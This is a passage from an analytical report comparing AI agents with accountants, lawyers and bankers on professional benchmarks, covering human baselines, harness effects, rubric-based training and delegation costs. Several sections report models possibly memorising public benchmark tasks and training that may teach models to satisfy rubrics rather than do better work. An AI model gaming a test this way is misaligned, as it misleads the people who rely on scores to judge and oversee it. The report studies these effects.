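The 49-to-1 cost ratio between the accountants and Opus 5 reflects both speed and accuracy. The accountants met only 37% of the criteria and cost about $3.80 per criterion attempted. An accountant who worked at the same pace but met every criterion would therefore cost about 18 times as much per criterion as Opus 5.

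Like OpenAI's estimate for GDPval, the comparison leaves out the cost of checking the output. At $0.21 per criterion, a run on a table with 14 criteria costs about $3. A 15-minute review by an accountant earning $40 an hour would cost about $10, more than three times as much as the run. The total would still be far below the cost of having an accountant do the work.

Costs rise on the full benchmark. When Benchek and colleagues gave Fable 5 a budget of $50 per task, it cost $32.36 per task on average and met 55.2% of the criteria, or about $4.30 per criterion met. Muse Spark 1.1 scored slightly lower but cost $5.25 per task, or about $0.74 per criterion met. The 49-to-1 ratio therefore depends heavily on the model and on how hard the tasks are.

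### Why the study couldn't measure AI assistance

Mercor originally wanted to measure how much AI helps accountants. The usual method is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. But Opus 5 already scored perfectly on its own, so no accountant could improve on it.

Suppose one accountant checks the AI's table line by line and another submits it unread. Both score 100%, which is 63 points above the unassisted average. That 63-point gap measures the AI's ability and doesn't show whether the accountant contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a task hard enough that the AI alone gets some of it wrong.

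Another solution is a task with no maximum score. Unlike a set of accounts, which can't be improved once it is correct, a program can nearly always be made a little faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

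In a field study that MIT Sloan describes, accountants who used AI software finished their monthly close 7.5 days sooner than those who did not, though firms that adopt such software may differ in other ways.

### How one missed invoice can ruin a score

Barton explains that the task writers originally designed the tasks to make models fail. As they made the tasks harder, they added requirements that were easy to overlook and built on one another, so one missed number could lead to a very low score.

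In an invented example, an accountant closing the books for December misses an $8,000 repair invoice that arrived in January:

| Figure | Correct | Without the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cash at bank | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Repairs | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Unpaid bills | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Total expenses | $420,000 | $412,000 |
| Profit before tax | $80,000 | $88,000 |
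| Tax at 25% | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Profit after tax | $60,000 | $66,000 |

If each figure is one criterion, a single oversight lowers the accountant's score to 25%. A manager who spotted it would write one comment, and the accountant could correct the table in minutes. An accountant who didn't understand how to do a close might get the same score.

The same rules applied to Opus 5, which made no mistakes, so the scoring can't explain why it won. But the rules magnified the accountants' mistakes, making the accountants look much further behind than they were.

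The number of traps also matters. An accountant with a 90% chance of catching each trap would catch all ten only 35% of the time. Each trap may be realistic, as one of the task writers insisted, but ten in one close is probably unusual.

Choosing tasks that are hard for models can favour people if the tasks target weaknesses that people don't share. For example, Mercor notes that the examples in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, were deliberately hard for OpenAI's models, which would tend to make anyone else who takes the test, including physicians, look better by comparison. But adding more details to check makes an accounting close harder for people too. Newer models then learned to handle the details, while people didn't get any better at it.

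The task writers had predicted an average of 30% for junior accountants and 55% for mid-level ones. Barton calls the participants junior, although many employers would call a licensed accountant with more than five years' experience mid-level or senior. Either way, 37% is close to what the writers expected given the test's design. Accountants must do better in their everyday work, because no company could function if most of its month-end figures were wrong.

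### The experts who got almost everything right

Another set of human results from Mercor points in the opposite direction. Before releasing APEX-Accounting, Mercor gave 20 of the full tasks to independent experts who had never seen them and had only the request and the company's files. Their answers agreed with the gold outputs on 273 of 276 criteria (98.9%), and all three disagreements were in one task.

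If this were a test score, it would be an all-pass rate of 95%, compared with 9.5% for the best model in July. The 20 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy, since they had about as many criteria as the average task in the benchmark. Based on these figures, experts would be far ahead of AI on harder versions of the tasks that the 12 accountants mostly got wrong.

However, Benchek and colleagues used the exercise to look for faulty tasks, not to test people. A reviewer looking for a second defensible answer may overlook a slip that a judge would penalise. The experts may also have been more experienced than the participants in the October study, since the people who built the benchmark had spent a median of 11 years in the profession, about twice as long as the participants. Someone checking a task also has more reason to take their time than someone completing four in a row.

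For these reasons, 98.9% is probably too high for a human baseline and 37% too low. The 62-point gap between them is larger than the 32-point gap between the best and worst models on the July leaderboard. Any claim that AI now outperforms accountants therefore depends on which accountants took the test and how much time and help they had.

### Beating accountants on a test and doing their job

The October study is good evidence that Opus 5 beats accountants like these on this kind of table. It is weaker evidence that Opus 5 can do an accountant's job, because the tasks leave out a lot of that job.

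The study used simplified tasks. On the full versions, even the leading models miss more than a quarter of the criteria. Mercor removed 24 tasks that required the agent to ask for missing information or refuse to continue, so the full benchmark, like APEX-Agents, doesn't test whether an agent asks when it should.

Bookkeeping and the monthly close are also only part of accounting. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) lists tax, audit, multi-currency accounting and external reporting among the areas the benchmark doesn't cover. Accountants also talk to clients and get to know a company over the years. Such gaps are common. The 29 benchmarks in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* cover 924 of the 18,797 work tasks listed for US occupations, or about 5%.

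Barton agrees that the results don't mean accountants can be replaced, but expects substantial productivity gains. That seems reasonable for work that resembles the test. If a model can fill in a reconciliation table in ten minutes for a few dollars, a firm can have it produce the first draft and pay an accountant to check it, even if the model can't deal with the client.

Barton also argues that benchmarks should move on to work that was previously impossible or too expensive for people to do. This would suit Mercor, which trains and evaluates models for AI developers and is now selling the same services to other companies (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). It would also make human baselines harder to obtain, since people can't provide a useful score on a task that none of them can finish.

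### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer study would use tasks drawn at random from real closes, without making them harder. If the aim is to compare AI with accountants as they normally work, the accountants should know the company, have a normal deadline and be able to ask a colleague. The agent should have the previous months' files and someone to answer its questions.

The study should also include accountants with different levels of experience and report each level separately, because an average across juniors and managers would depend mainly on how many of each took part. A senior accountant could then review all the work without knowing who or what had produced it, and record how long each piece took to correct. The missed invoice in the example above would count as a few minutes of correction instead of six failed criteria.

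Such a study would be expensive, and most benchmarks settle for less:

| Human check | Example | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time estimate | *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*: 1 to 8 hours per task, 3.5 on average | How long an expert should need |
| Gold output | APEX-Agents, where Vidgen and colleagues published one for every task | That an expert could produce a passing answer |
| Second attempt by another expert | APEX-Accounting, 20 tasks | Whether experts agree on the answer |
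| Comparison with a professional's work | GDPval | How often the agent's work is at least as good as one person's |
| Scores under similar test conditions | The October study | How often people meet the criteria |

Time estimates can be wrong, as Mercor found when other experts tried 96 APEX-Agents tasks. A gold output is an even weaker baseline because the expert who writes it also writes the rubric, so it scores 100% by design. Using that as the human score would assume professionals never make mistakes.

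A few other tests include scores for people. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* describes a test in which outsourced accountants and 13 general-purpose models classified the same 2,000 transactions. Five models beat the accountants, the first time any had done so. Digits ran the test, and its own product came first with 97.8%, so the result needs independent confirmation. Outsourced accountants may also know less about a business than its own staff.

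Fortune (2025) describes a legal test in which ChatGPT outscored human lawyers. Critics objected that the test omitted well-known legal tools such as Harvey and all other leading general-purpose models. Adding the missing models is easier than fixing a weak human baseline, because researchers can run them on the same tasks without hiring the lawyers again.

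## How the benchmarks' designs and rankings differ

The main benchmarks differ in almost every part of their design. The table gives the latest top score for each, and a dash marks missing information.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Expert time per task | Environment | Output | Grading | Pass standard | Latest top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Projects that professionals acted out | About 2 hours | Project files, mail and chat | Mostly a short message | AI judge, about 4 criteria | Every criterion | 84.2%, November 2026 |
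| BankerToolBench | Jobs that bankers had done | 5 hours | Data room, filings, market data | Workbooks, slides, reports | AI agent, about 150 weighted criteria | None (average score) | 58.1, April 2026 |
| Harvey's LAB | Modelled on client matters | – | Closed folder | Legal documents | Two AI judges, about 60 criteria | Every criterion | 27.1%, November 2026 |
| GDPval | Work products from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Web, few or no files | Mostly office files | Experts compare it with a professional's work | At least as good | 74%, February 2026 |
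| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | 29 hours | Input files, web, design software | Mostly visual media | Three people | A client would accept it | 16.1%, July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Projects that experts had completed | Days or weeks | Virtual computer | Files | Mostly code | Full marks | 45.9%, November 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Four projects lasting several weeks | – | Thousands of files and messages | Models, slides, mock-ups | AI judges, rubric and comparisons | None (Elo rating) | 1811, December 2026 |
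| GDPx | Tasks from 14 data companies | – | – | – | – | Pass or fail in finance and law | 19.3%, November 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax experts' workflows | – | Client files, about 30 per task | Tax work products | AI agent with a rubric | 95% of criteria | 10.8%, October 2026 |
| APEX-Accounting | Ten invented companies at month-end | – | Accounting software, spreadsheets, PDFs | A message | AI judge, about 14 criteria | None (average score) | 71.5%, November 2026 |
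| Finance Agent 2.1 | Analysts' research questions | 16 minutes | Research tools | Written answer | – | Correct answer | 69.5%, November 2026 |

The APEX-Agents score is Mercor's figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the time of about 2 hours is Brand and Burnham's average for the benchmark's original version. Brand and Burnham also report the 74% on GDPval, which is GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Human graders produced that score, whereas Mercor and Artificial Analysis use AI judges when they run GDPval.

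### What moves scores most

Task length does not reliably predict a benchmark's top score. Agents do better on APEX-Agents tasks that take an expert over an hour than on Finance Agent questions that take 16 minutes. They also complete a far larger share of the projects in Agents' Last Exam, which took experts days or weeks, than of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The pass standard matters much more. In Lau and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.1 points but passed only 16% of the tasks. In law, the best agent meets 96% of the criteria but passes 27% of the tasks.

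Designers also control scores by choosing which tasks to keep. Mercor, for example, dropped the accounting tasks that were too easy for models. A top score of 10% can therefore mean that AI can't do a kind of work, or that the designers removed the tasks it could do.

Lau and colleagues showed GDPval and APEX-Agents to the bankers they worked with, who found the tasks oversimplified or artificial and thought the incomplete rubrics could reward unusable work. These bankers were helping to build a rival benchmark, but their complaint has some basis, since the original APEX-Agents has short rubrics and only 17% of its banking tasks require a file.

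Web access can make a benchmark easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, and that about 5% are written as if it were still an earlier date. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. An agent can now look up what happened, so its score could rise without any improvement in the model.

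### The same model in another harness

Brand and Burnham argue that the special-purpose tools in the original APEX-Agents may hide what models can do. Many of the tools are wrappers around well-known Python libraries, which models probably use more skilfully than an unfamiliar set of commands. Brand and Burnham suspect that a simple coding harness such as Claude Code would get better results.

While developing its legal model, Tenet, Harvey gave agents command-line access to the files for the APEX-Agents law tasks. Kimi K3 scored 67.5%, up from the 58.8% that Mercor had reported, and Claude Fable 5's score rose by 7.7 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 4.2 points. The benchmark's own tools seem to hold back some models and help others, so replacing them would change the ranking as well as the scores.

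Two Stanford students found the same pattern in a course project in spring 2026. They built a harness for Harvey's LAB that identifies the type of legal task, ties each part of the output to a source document, and makes the model record its findings in a structured form before drafting. It then checks the draft and has the model fix it. Without any change to the model itself, this harness raised the share of criteria met by the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 188 held-out tasks to 69%, from 40% with Harvey's default harness.

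The same harness lowered GPT-5.5's result from 85% to 76%. The students had refined the harness over about 200 rounds with the small model, and they suggest that a procedure that helps a weak model can hinder a strong one. Even with the better harness, Qwen3.5-9B passed no tasks under all-pass grading.

A model's score can also depend on whether it runs as a single agent or as a team of agents. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports that its model for complex work scored 9.3 points higher on GDPval as a team.

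| Model and test | First harness | Second harness | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, legal criteria met | Harvey's default: 40.3% | The students' harness: 69.1% | +29 |
| GPT-5.5, legal criteria met | Harvey's default: 85.5% | The students' harness: 75.6% | −10 |
| Kimi K3, APEX-Agents law tasks | Mercor's: 58.8% | Harvey's, with a command line: 67.5% | +9 |
| Apodex 1.1, GDPval | One agent: 69.5 | Team of agents: 78.8 | +9 |
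| Claude Opus 4.6, BankerToolBench | OpenCode: 53.2 | Goose: 52.9 | 0 |

The banking result shows that the harness doesn't always matter, but where it does, its effect is large compared with the gaps between models. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, losing nine points would drop the first-place model to about 31st.

### First in finance, 37th in law

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Finance Agent with 69.5% and third on Mercor's list for APEX-Agents 1.1 with 80.1%. On Vals AI's version of Harvey's legal test, it scored 5.0% and tied with two other models for 37th out of 44 models.

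The exact legal rank means little. A score of 5.0% on 120 tasks is about six passes, and the margin of error would allow any place from about 27th to last. But the contrast with finance is too large to be chance, and Anthropic's other recent models show it too:

| Model | Finance Agent | Vals AI's legal test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 37th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3rd | 29th |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7th | 28th |
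| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13th | 40th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 27th | 12th |
| Muse Spark Open | 28th | 3rd |

Of the top 38 models on Finance Agent, 37 also have a legal score. The rank correlation between their scores on the two tests is only about 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The four Claude models account for much of the disagreement, and without them the correlation rises to about 0.54. Adding weaker models would probably raise both figures.

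Refusals can't explain Fable 5.2's score unless Anthropic's safeguards have become much stricter about legal work. The safeguards block some requests to Fable models, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers can either count a blocked request as a failure or pass it to an older Claude model. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting the tasks that needed an older model as failures lowers Fable 5.1's legal score from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task. This doesn't show how many of the failed tasks involved a blocked request. But when Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on 120 legal tasks in July, it had to use the older model only once.

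The harness and judges don't fully explain Fable 5.2's low score on the legal test either. Artificial Analysis runs the test with a different harness and three different judges, and the model still scores only 7.2%. The judges are unlikely to be biased against Claude, because both panels include a Claude model.

Fable 5.2 also doesn't seem to be bad at law in general. On APEX-Agents 1.1, it scores 80.1% overall and, according to Mercor, 80.9% in banking, but it isn't in the top three in law or consulting. Its law score must therefore be between about 67% and 74%, not far below the best (76.7%). The APEX-Agents law tasks mostly require short answers, while Harvey's require long documents. But Fable 5.2 is third on AA-Briefcase, which also requires complete deliverables, so long outputs alone can't be the problem.

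All-pass grading exaggerates Fable 5.2's weakness in legal work. In Artificial Analysis' results, Fable 5.2 met 91.0% of the legal criteria, compared with 94.4% for the leader. On a 60-criterion task, Fable 5.2 would miss about five criteria and the leader about three.

Nobody has established the cause. One plausible explanation is that recent Claude models leave out a few details that Harvey's rubrics require, and that other developers have trained their models to include them. Claude models led the legal test from May to July, before most of the current competitors came out. Comparing the criteria that Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon miss on the same tasks would help test this explanation.

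Bennett and colleagues consider differences between rankings a strength, because identical rankings would hide what each model is good and bad at. That is true if the differences come from the models' skills, but if they come from the harness or the pass standard, a firm could choose the wrong model for its own set-up.

### Training on rubrics

Mercor, Handshake AI and Surge AI all publish benchmarks and sell expert-made data to AI developers. Low scores help them sell more data, and they decide how hard the tasks are and what counts as a pass. Harvey has a different conflict of interest, because Tenet now competes on the benchmark that Harvey created. These interests are a reason to give more weight to results from outside testers, though they don't make the companies' own scores wrong.

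A rubric can be used for training as well as testing. The model attempts a task several times, a judge grades each attempt against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked in the better ones. Lau and colleagues trained models this way on 80 BankerToolBench tasks and tested them on the other 20. Qwen 3 4B's score rose from 1 to 13 out of 100, and Qwen 3 32B's rose from 3 to 14. The researchers found no sign that the models were cheating the judge. However, models that start near zero may gain a lot just from learning to use the tools and save a file.

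The Stanford students also trained Qwen3.5-9B on legal rubrics. The trained model met 67% of the criteria in the default harness, almost as many as the untrained model met in the special harness.

Harvey did this on a much larger scale. It trained Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's, partly using data from Mercor. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect output. The resulting model, Tenet, passed almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks, a gain of nine points. It gained two points on the contracts extension, which is only one more of the 50 held-out tasks.

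Tenet was not trained on these held-out tasks, so it can't have memorised the answers. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of tasks just like them. Such a model might have become better at legal work, or only at satisfying this kind of rubric.

Harvey's other results are mixed evidence that Tenet's gains extend beyond LAB. Tenet also beat Kimi K3 on RedlineBench and the APEX-Agents law tasks, which weren't part of its training. The RedlineBench gain is the better evidence, because Harvey used that benchmark's standard harness. On APEX-Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in Harvey's own harness and compared the result with Mercor's published scores, but that harness alone added almost nine points to Kimi K3's score. On the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning, Tenet hardly improved (36.0% to 36.8%). Harvey attributes the gains on LAB to more detailed answers and better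 citations, so Tenet may have learned to write more complete documents without becoming much better at legal reasoning.

### Lower scores on new tasks

Mercor has written 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval and compares models' scores on them with their scores on 213 of GDPval's public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the new ones. These percentages are averages of an AI judge's scores, not win rates like OpenAI's.

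The table combines Mercor's November results with an earlier Mercor ranking:

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |

Models may score higher on the public tasks because they have memorised some of these tasks, which have been online since 2025, or because the new tasks are harder. The scores fit the second explanation better. Public scores are all between 84% and 89%, as expected if the public tasks had become too easy to separate the models, while scores on the new tasks are much more spread out. The gap between public and new scores has also shrunk in newer models, even though they have had more time to learn the public tasks.

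Mercor's extension of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, shows the opposite pattern. Fable 5's score fell from 95.9% on the public tasks to 78.7% on the new ones, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored about the same on both (77.8% and 78.7%). If the new tasks were just harder, both models should have lost points. The new set has only 50 tasks, but the results suggest that some models benefited from knowing the public ones.

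OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also gives direct evidence of memorisation on that benchmark. Every leading model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A similar check on GDPval would show whether models can recite parts of the professionals' deliverables. Another option is to run a model that finished training before GDPval came out. If that model also scored lower on the new tasks, the reason would have to be difficulty, not memorisation.

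On Harvey's LAB, public tasks don't seem to give models much of an advantage. The top five models on Mercor's list average 23.7% there, on tasks that Mercor describes as public, and 23.0% on the private tasks that Vals AI uses. Mercor's judge may be stricter, which could hide some memorisation, and Mercor's scores have margins of error of about five points.

Lau and colleagues asked developers not to train on BankerToolBench's public tasks and kept similar tasks private. Bennett and colleagues argue that open data lets users see which tasks a model failed and why, and they plan to keep revising their benchmark. To have Tenet tested on an older Mercor benchmark, Harvey gave Mercor access to it, and Mercor ran it on 100 private tasks without showing Harvey the tasks or the individual scores.

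Private tasks make memorisation much less likely, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. LAB's held-out set contained criteria that were impossible to meet until Harvey removed them. Outside lawyers could have found such faults if the tasks had been public.

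## Whether scores predict useful work in firms

A firm choosing an agent wants to know whether a higher-scoring model will save its staff time or improve their work. The most direct test would be to give employees models with different scores and measure what they produce. One researcher has run a similar test with consultants, analysts and managers. Most of the other evidence comes from trials of older chatbots or from programming, where software can check much of the work.

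### More delegation and more checking

Brand and Burnham concluded in February 2026 that AI with high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would change how people do their jobs, but that the scores wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs. Their main reason is that the tasks are self-contained. The agent gets one request, works alone and hands in one result, whereas a consultant usually goes back to the client several times to find out what the client wants. The tasks also leave out the company policies and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind.

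Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. They think agents will become more useful in practice as benchmark scores rise, but mainly agents that assist with individual tasks.

In the survey behind APEX-Agents, professionals spent 47% of their time on core work. If an agent did all of it instantly and nobody had to check the results, the other 53% of the week would remain, so a professional could do at most 1.9 times as much (1 / 0.53). If delegating and checking took half as long as the core work takes now, the figure would be 1.3. Both rough estimates assume that agents don't also shorten meetings and administration.

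### Matching the claim to the test

Hua and colleagues want benchmark authors to state exactly what a score is evidence of. They ask them to name the work activity, such as analysis or advising, and describe the setting, including the files, the tools, the agent's role and the stage of the work. They also want benchmarks to grade whatever the next person in the process would receive, not just a final answer.

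One GDPval task, for example, is to build a tool that assesses how risky it is to give an applicant a federal grant. A good result shows that an agent can build such a tool from a detailed brief, but not that the agent can administer grants, because nobody used the tool to review an application.

Hua and colleagues also sorted 12,464 task descriptions from a US database of occupations into 18 activities. Advising, coordinating and representing a client or organisation make up 13% of the descriptions, though their share of working hours may differ. Agents can hardly do this work in a test where they have nobody to talk to.

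The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common. Only 31.2% of the benchmark papers it reviewed compared the test with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The review predates the professional benchmarks, some of which are published with margins of error.

The review makes eight recommendations. The one on representative tasks is the hardest for professional benchmarks to meet, because Mercor and others deliberately kept tasks that models failed.

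Neither paper tests whether scores predict results at work. Hua and colleagues say claims about productivity need evidence from actual use, but acknowledge that such studies are expensive, often private and hard to compare.

### What happened in coding

Grupen and colleagues argue for taking scores seriously. They report that scores on three coding benchmarks jumped at about the time Harvey's own engineers noticed that agents had become much more useful. They also cite AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that coding agents basically started working in December. If the same happens in law, a jump in legal scores would be an early sign that firms should change how they work.

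Harvey sells legal agents and gives no measurements of its engineers' output, so this is weak evidence by itself. Trials by METR roughly fit the timing, though. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where METR allowed them to use AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced that result from METR's data and cites a follow-up from late 2025, in which nine returning developers took 18% to 25% less time with AI, depending on the averaging method. That sample is very small, and METR warns that selection may have distorted the result.

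*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes three earlier, larger trials with a total of 4,867 software engineers, who completed 26% more code changes when they had suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The paper also notes that average gains across whole occupations may be fairly modest at first.

How much agents help with coding may be a poor guide to how much they help in law and banking, because programmers can run automatic tests on an agent's work and lawyers can't. The same improvement in scores could therefore save a lawyer much less time than it saves a programmer.

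### Trials with law students and consultants

Researchers have run several randomized trials in law and consulting, in which chance decides who gets AI or which tasks they can use it for. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) tested GPT-4. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a later trial at the University of Minnesota. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) covered consulting, data analysis and management.

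| Trial | Participants | AI help | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Law students | GPT-4, from 2023 | Much faster work, with small and uneven gains in quality |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students | o1-preview and Vincent AI, from 2024 | Productivity up 50% to 130% in five of six tasks |
| Minnesota, 2026 | About 100 law students | Newer tools than in earlier trials | Performance up nearly 60% |
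| Merali | Over 500 consultants, analysts and managers | One of 13 chatbots, up to 2025 | Base pay per minute up 81%, grades up 18% |

The number of students in the second trial comes from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), and AI improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks. Two law firms helped fund the trial. OpenAI and the owner of Vincent AI provided free access but no money.

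Productivity in that trial means quality points per minute, which can rise even when the work gets worse. A student who earns 50 points in 25 minutes is twice as productive by this measure as one who earns 60 points in an hour, but a partner might prefer the slower student's memo. Quality rose on four tasks, which makes this less of a concern.

In the Minnesota trial, students who used AI early in a project understood the legal principles just as well later. According to TaxProf Blog, AI tended to improve weak first drafts but made the best ones worse.

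None of these trials tested agents that search a firm's files and build complete workbooks, and most of the participants in the legal trials had little or no experience of legal practice. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that, across the field, trials in controlled settings are good at isolating the effect of AI but often lack realism. In finance, the October accountant study couldn't measure how much AI helps because the AI scored 100% by itself.

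### A better model, but no better work

Merali's trial comes closest to testing whether scores predict results, because participants used 13 models and Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers. He recruited most participants through the online platform Prolific and rejected about 90% of applicants. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, plus another $15 if an experienced professional gave the work at least five out of seven.

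On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the average grades were roughly:

| | With a weaker model | With one of the strongest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5 to 6 |
| Person using the model | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Person without AI | 3.5 | 3.5 |

People improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Many could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so a manager who picked a model because its own answers got high grades would have got faster work, but not better work.

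Participants may not have recognised a good answer when the chatbot gave one. They may also have asked it for help with only part of the task, and so never received a complete answer to submit. Comparing their submissions with the chatbot's replies would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The figure of 8% a year may not apply to current agents, which can carry out steps in other software themselves. The chatbots in Merali's study had little access to tools. On tasks that required several of these steps, such as making a project timeline and emailing it, the gain in base pay per minute was small enough to be due to chance.

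A benchmark could also directly measure how well a model helps a person do a task. Xu and colleagues describe CentaurBench, which ranks models separately on doing a task and on guiding a weaker model through it. The weaker model stands in for the person, but it may follow advice more readily than a consultant would.

### Automatic grades and expert opinion

Even if better outputs help a firm, an automatic grade has to reflect what an experienced professional would accept. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a GPT-5-based grader on GDPval. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. When one judgment was a tie and the other was a win or a loss, it counted as half agreement.

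The five-point difference matters more when chance is taken into account, because two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree about 50% of the time. Above that level, the automatic grader achieved roughly three-quarters of the agreement that experts did. It also matched experts less well on outputs from the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to rate answers like their own more highly. Firms would have been more likely to use those outputs than most of the others.

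Expert approval doesn't guarantee that a deliverable is ready to use either. None of the bankers who rated BankerToolBench outputs would have sent one without changes. Experts who approve a financial model in a test also don't have to revise it when a client raises the price, as they might at work.

### When delegation pays

A firm can estimate whether to delegate a task by adding up four costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives a formula for the run, the checking and the redoing of work with errors that the checker catches. To the costs in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a firm should add the cost of errors that the checker misses:

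Expected cost = M + R + (1 − p) × [s × F + (1 − s) × L]

M is the cost of the run, R the cost of checking, F the cost of fixing a faulty draft, and L the cost of missing one. The share of drafts without a serious error is p, and the share of faulty drafts that the checker catches is s.

In an invented example, a memo takes an associate four hours at $100 an hour, or $400. An agent's run costs $10, and fixing a faulty draft takes two hours. The first row of the table gives the starting assumptions, and each of the others changes one of them:

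| Assumptions | Cost if 60% of drafts are sound | Cost if 80% are sound | Share needed to beat $400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A one-hour check catches 80% of faulty drafts, and a missed error costs $2,000 | $334 | $222 | 48% |
| The check takes three hours | $534 | $422 | 84% |
| The check catches only half of the faulty drafts | $550 | $330 | 74% |
| A missed error costs $10,000 | $974 | $542 | 87% |

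For the first row, where 60% of drafts are sound, the sum is 10 + 100 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2,000) = $334.

Raising the share of sound drafts from 60% to 80% saves $112 in the first row. Cutting the check from three hours to one saves $200 at either pass rate. An agent that gets 60% of memos right but takes one hour to check, because it links every claim to its source, could therefore cost less than one that gets 80% right but takes three hours ($334 against $422), even though leaderboards rank the second agent higher.

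The example assumes that the associate never makes a serious error, so counting human errors would make the agent compare better. A firm also can't use a benchmark's pass rate directly as p, because an all-pass failure may result from a formatting mistake and the benchmark's tasks may be harder than the firm's own.

Lijo applies similar reasoning to GDPval and argues that the time needed to review GPT-5's work would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times, even if faulty drafts took no time to fix.

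### How much to check

In the memo example, spending an hour checking each draft isn't worthwhile once fewer than 7% of drafts are faulty. But the firm has to establish that rate on its own work. By Lijo's method, it would need to check about 42 memos in a row without finding a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 7%.

Lijo also calculates how long a careful reviewer should spend on each draft. The more time the reviewer spends, the less likely an error is to escape, but each extra minute finds less than the one before:

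Checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − r)

Here q is the share of faulty drafts, κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error, c the minutes lost to a missed error, and r the minutes needed to repair one. When q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. The reviewer should then spend about 16 minutes on each draft if 20% of drafts are faulty, and about four minutes if 2% are. In both cases, the share of drafts that still go out with an error, q†, is 0.85%. In this example, a better model saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per draft but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

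This could partly explain why Merali found that newer models made work faster but no better. It can't explain why people made the strongest models' answers worse, because Lijo's reviewers only ever fix errors.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when an AI reviewer is given the wrong error rate. He planted a wrong figure in 30% of a set of short financial briefs and had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them against company filings. When he told the agent the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it that only 3% of briefs were faulty, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. Telling the agent to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped.

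A headline score could mislead people about how carefully they need to check an agent's work. A lawyer who knows only that Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria on Harvey's benchmark may check its memos much less carefully than one who knows that it passes 27.1% of the tasks.

Checking can also waste money. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 of the same briefs without any planted errors, and Lijo found no mistakes in them. Having Sonnet 5.5 review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs itself, and the reviews corrected nothing.

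### An early warning from 2023

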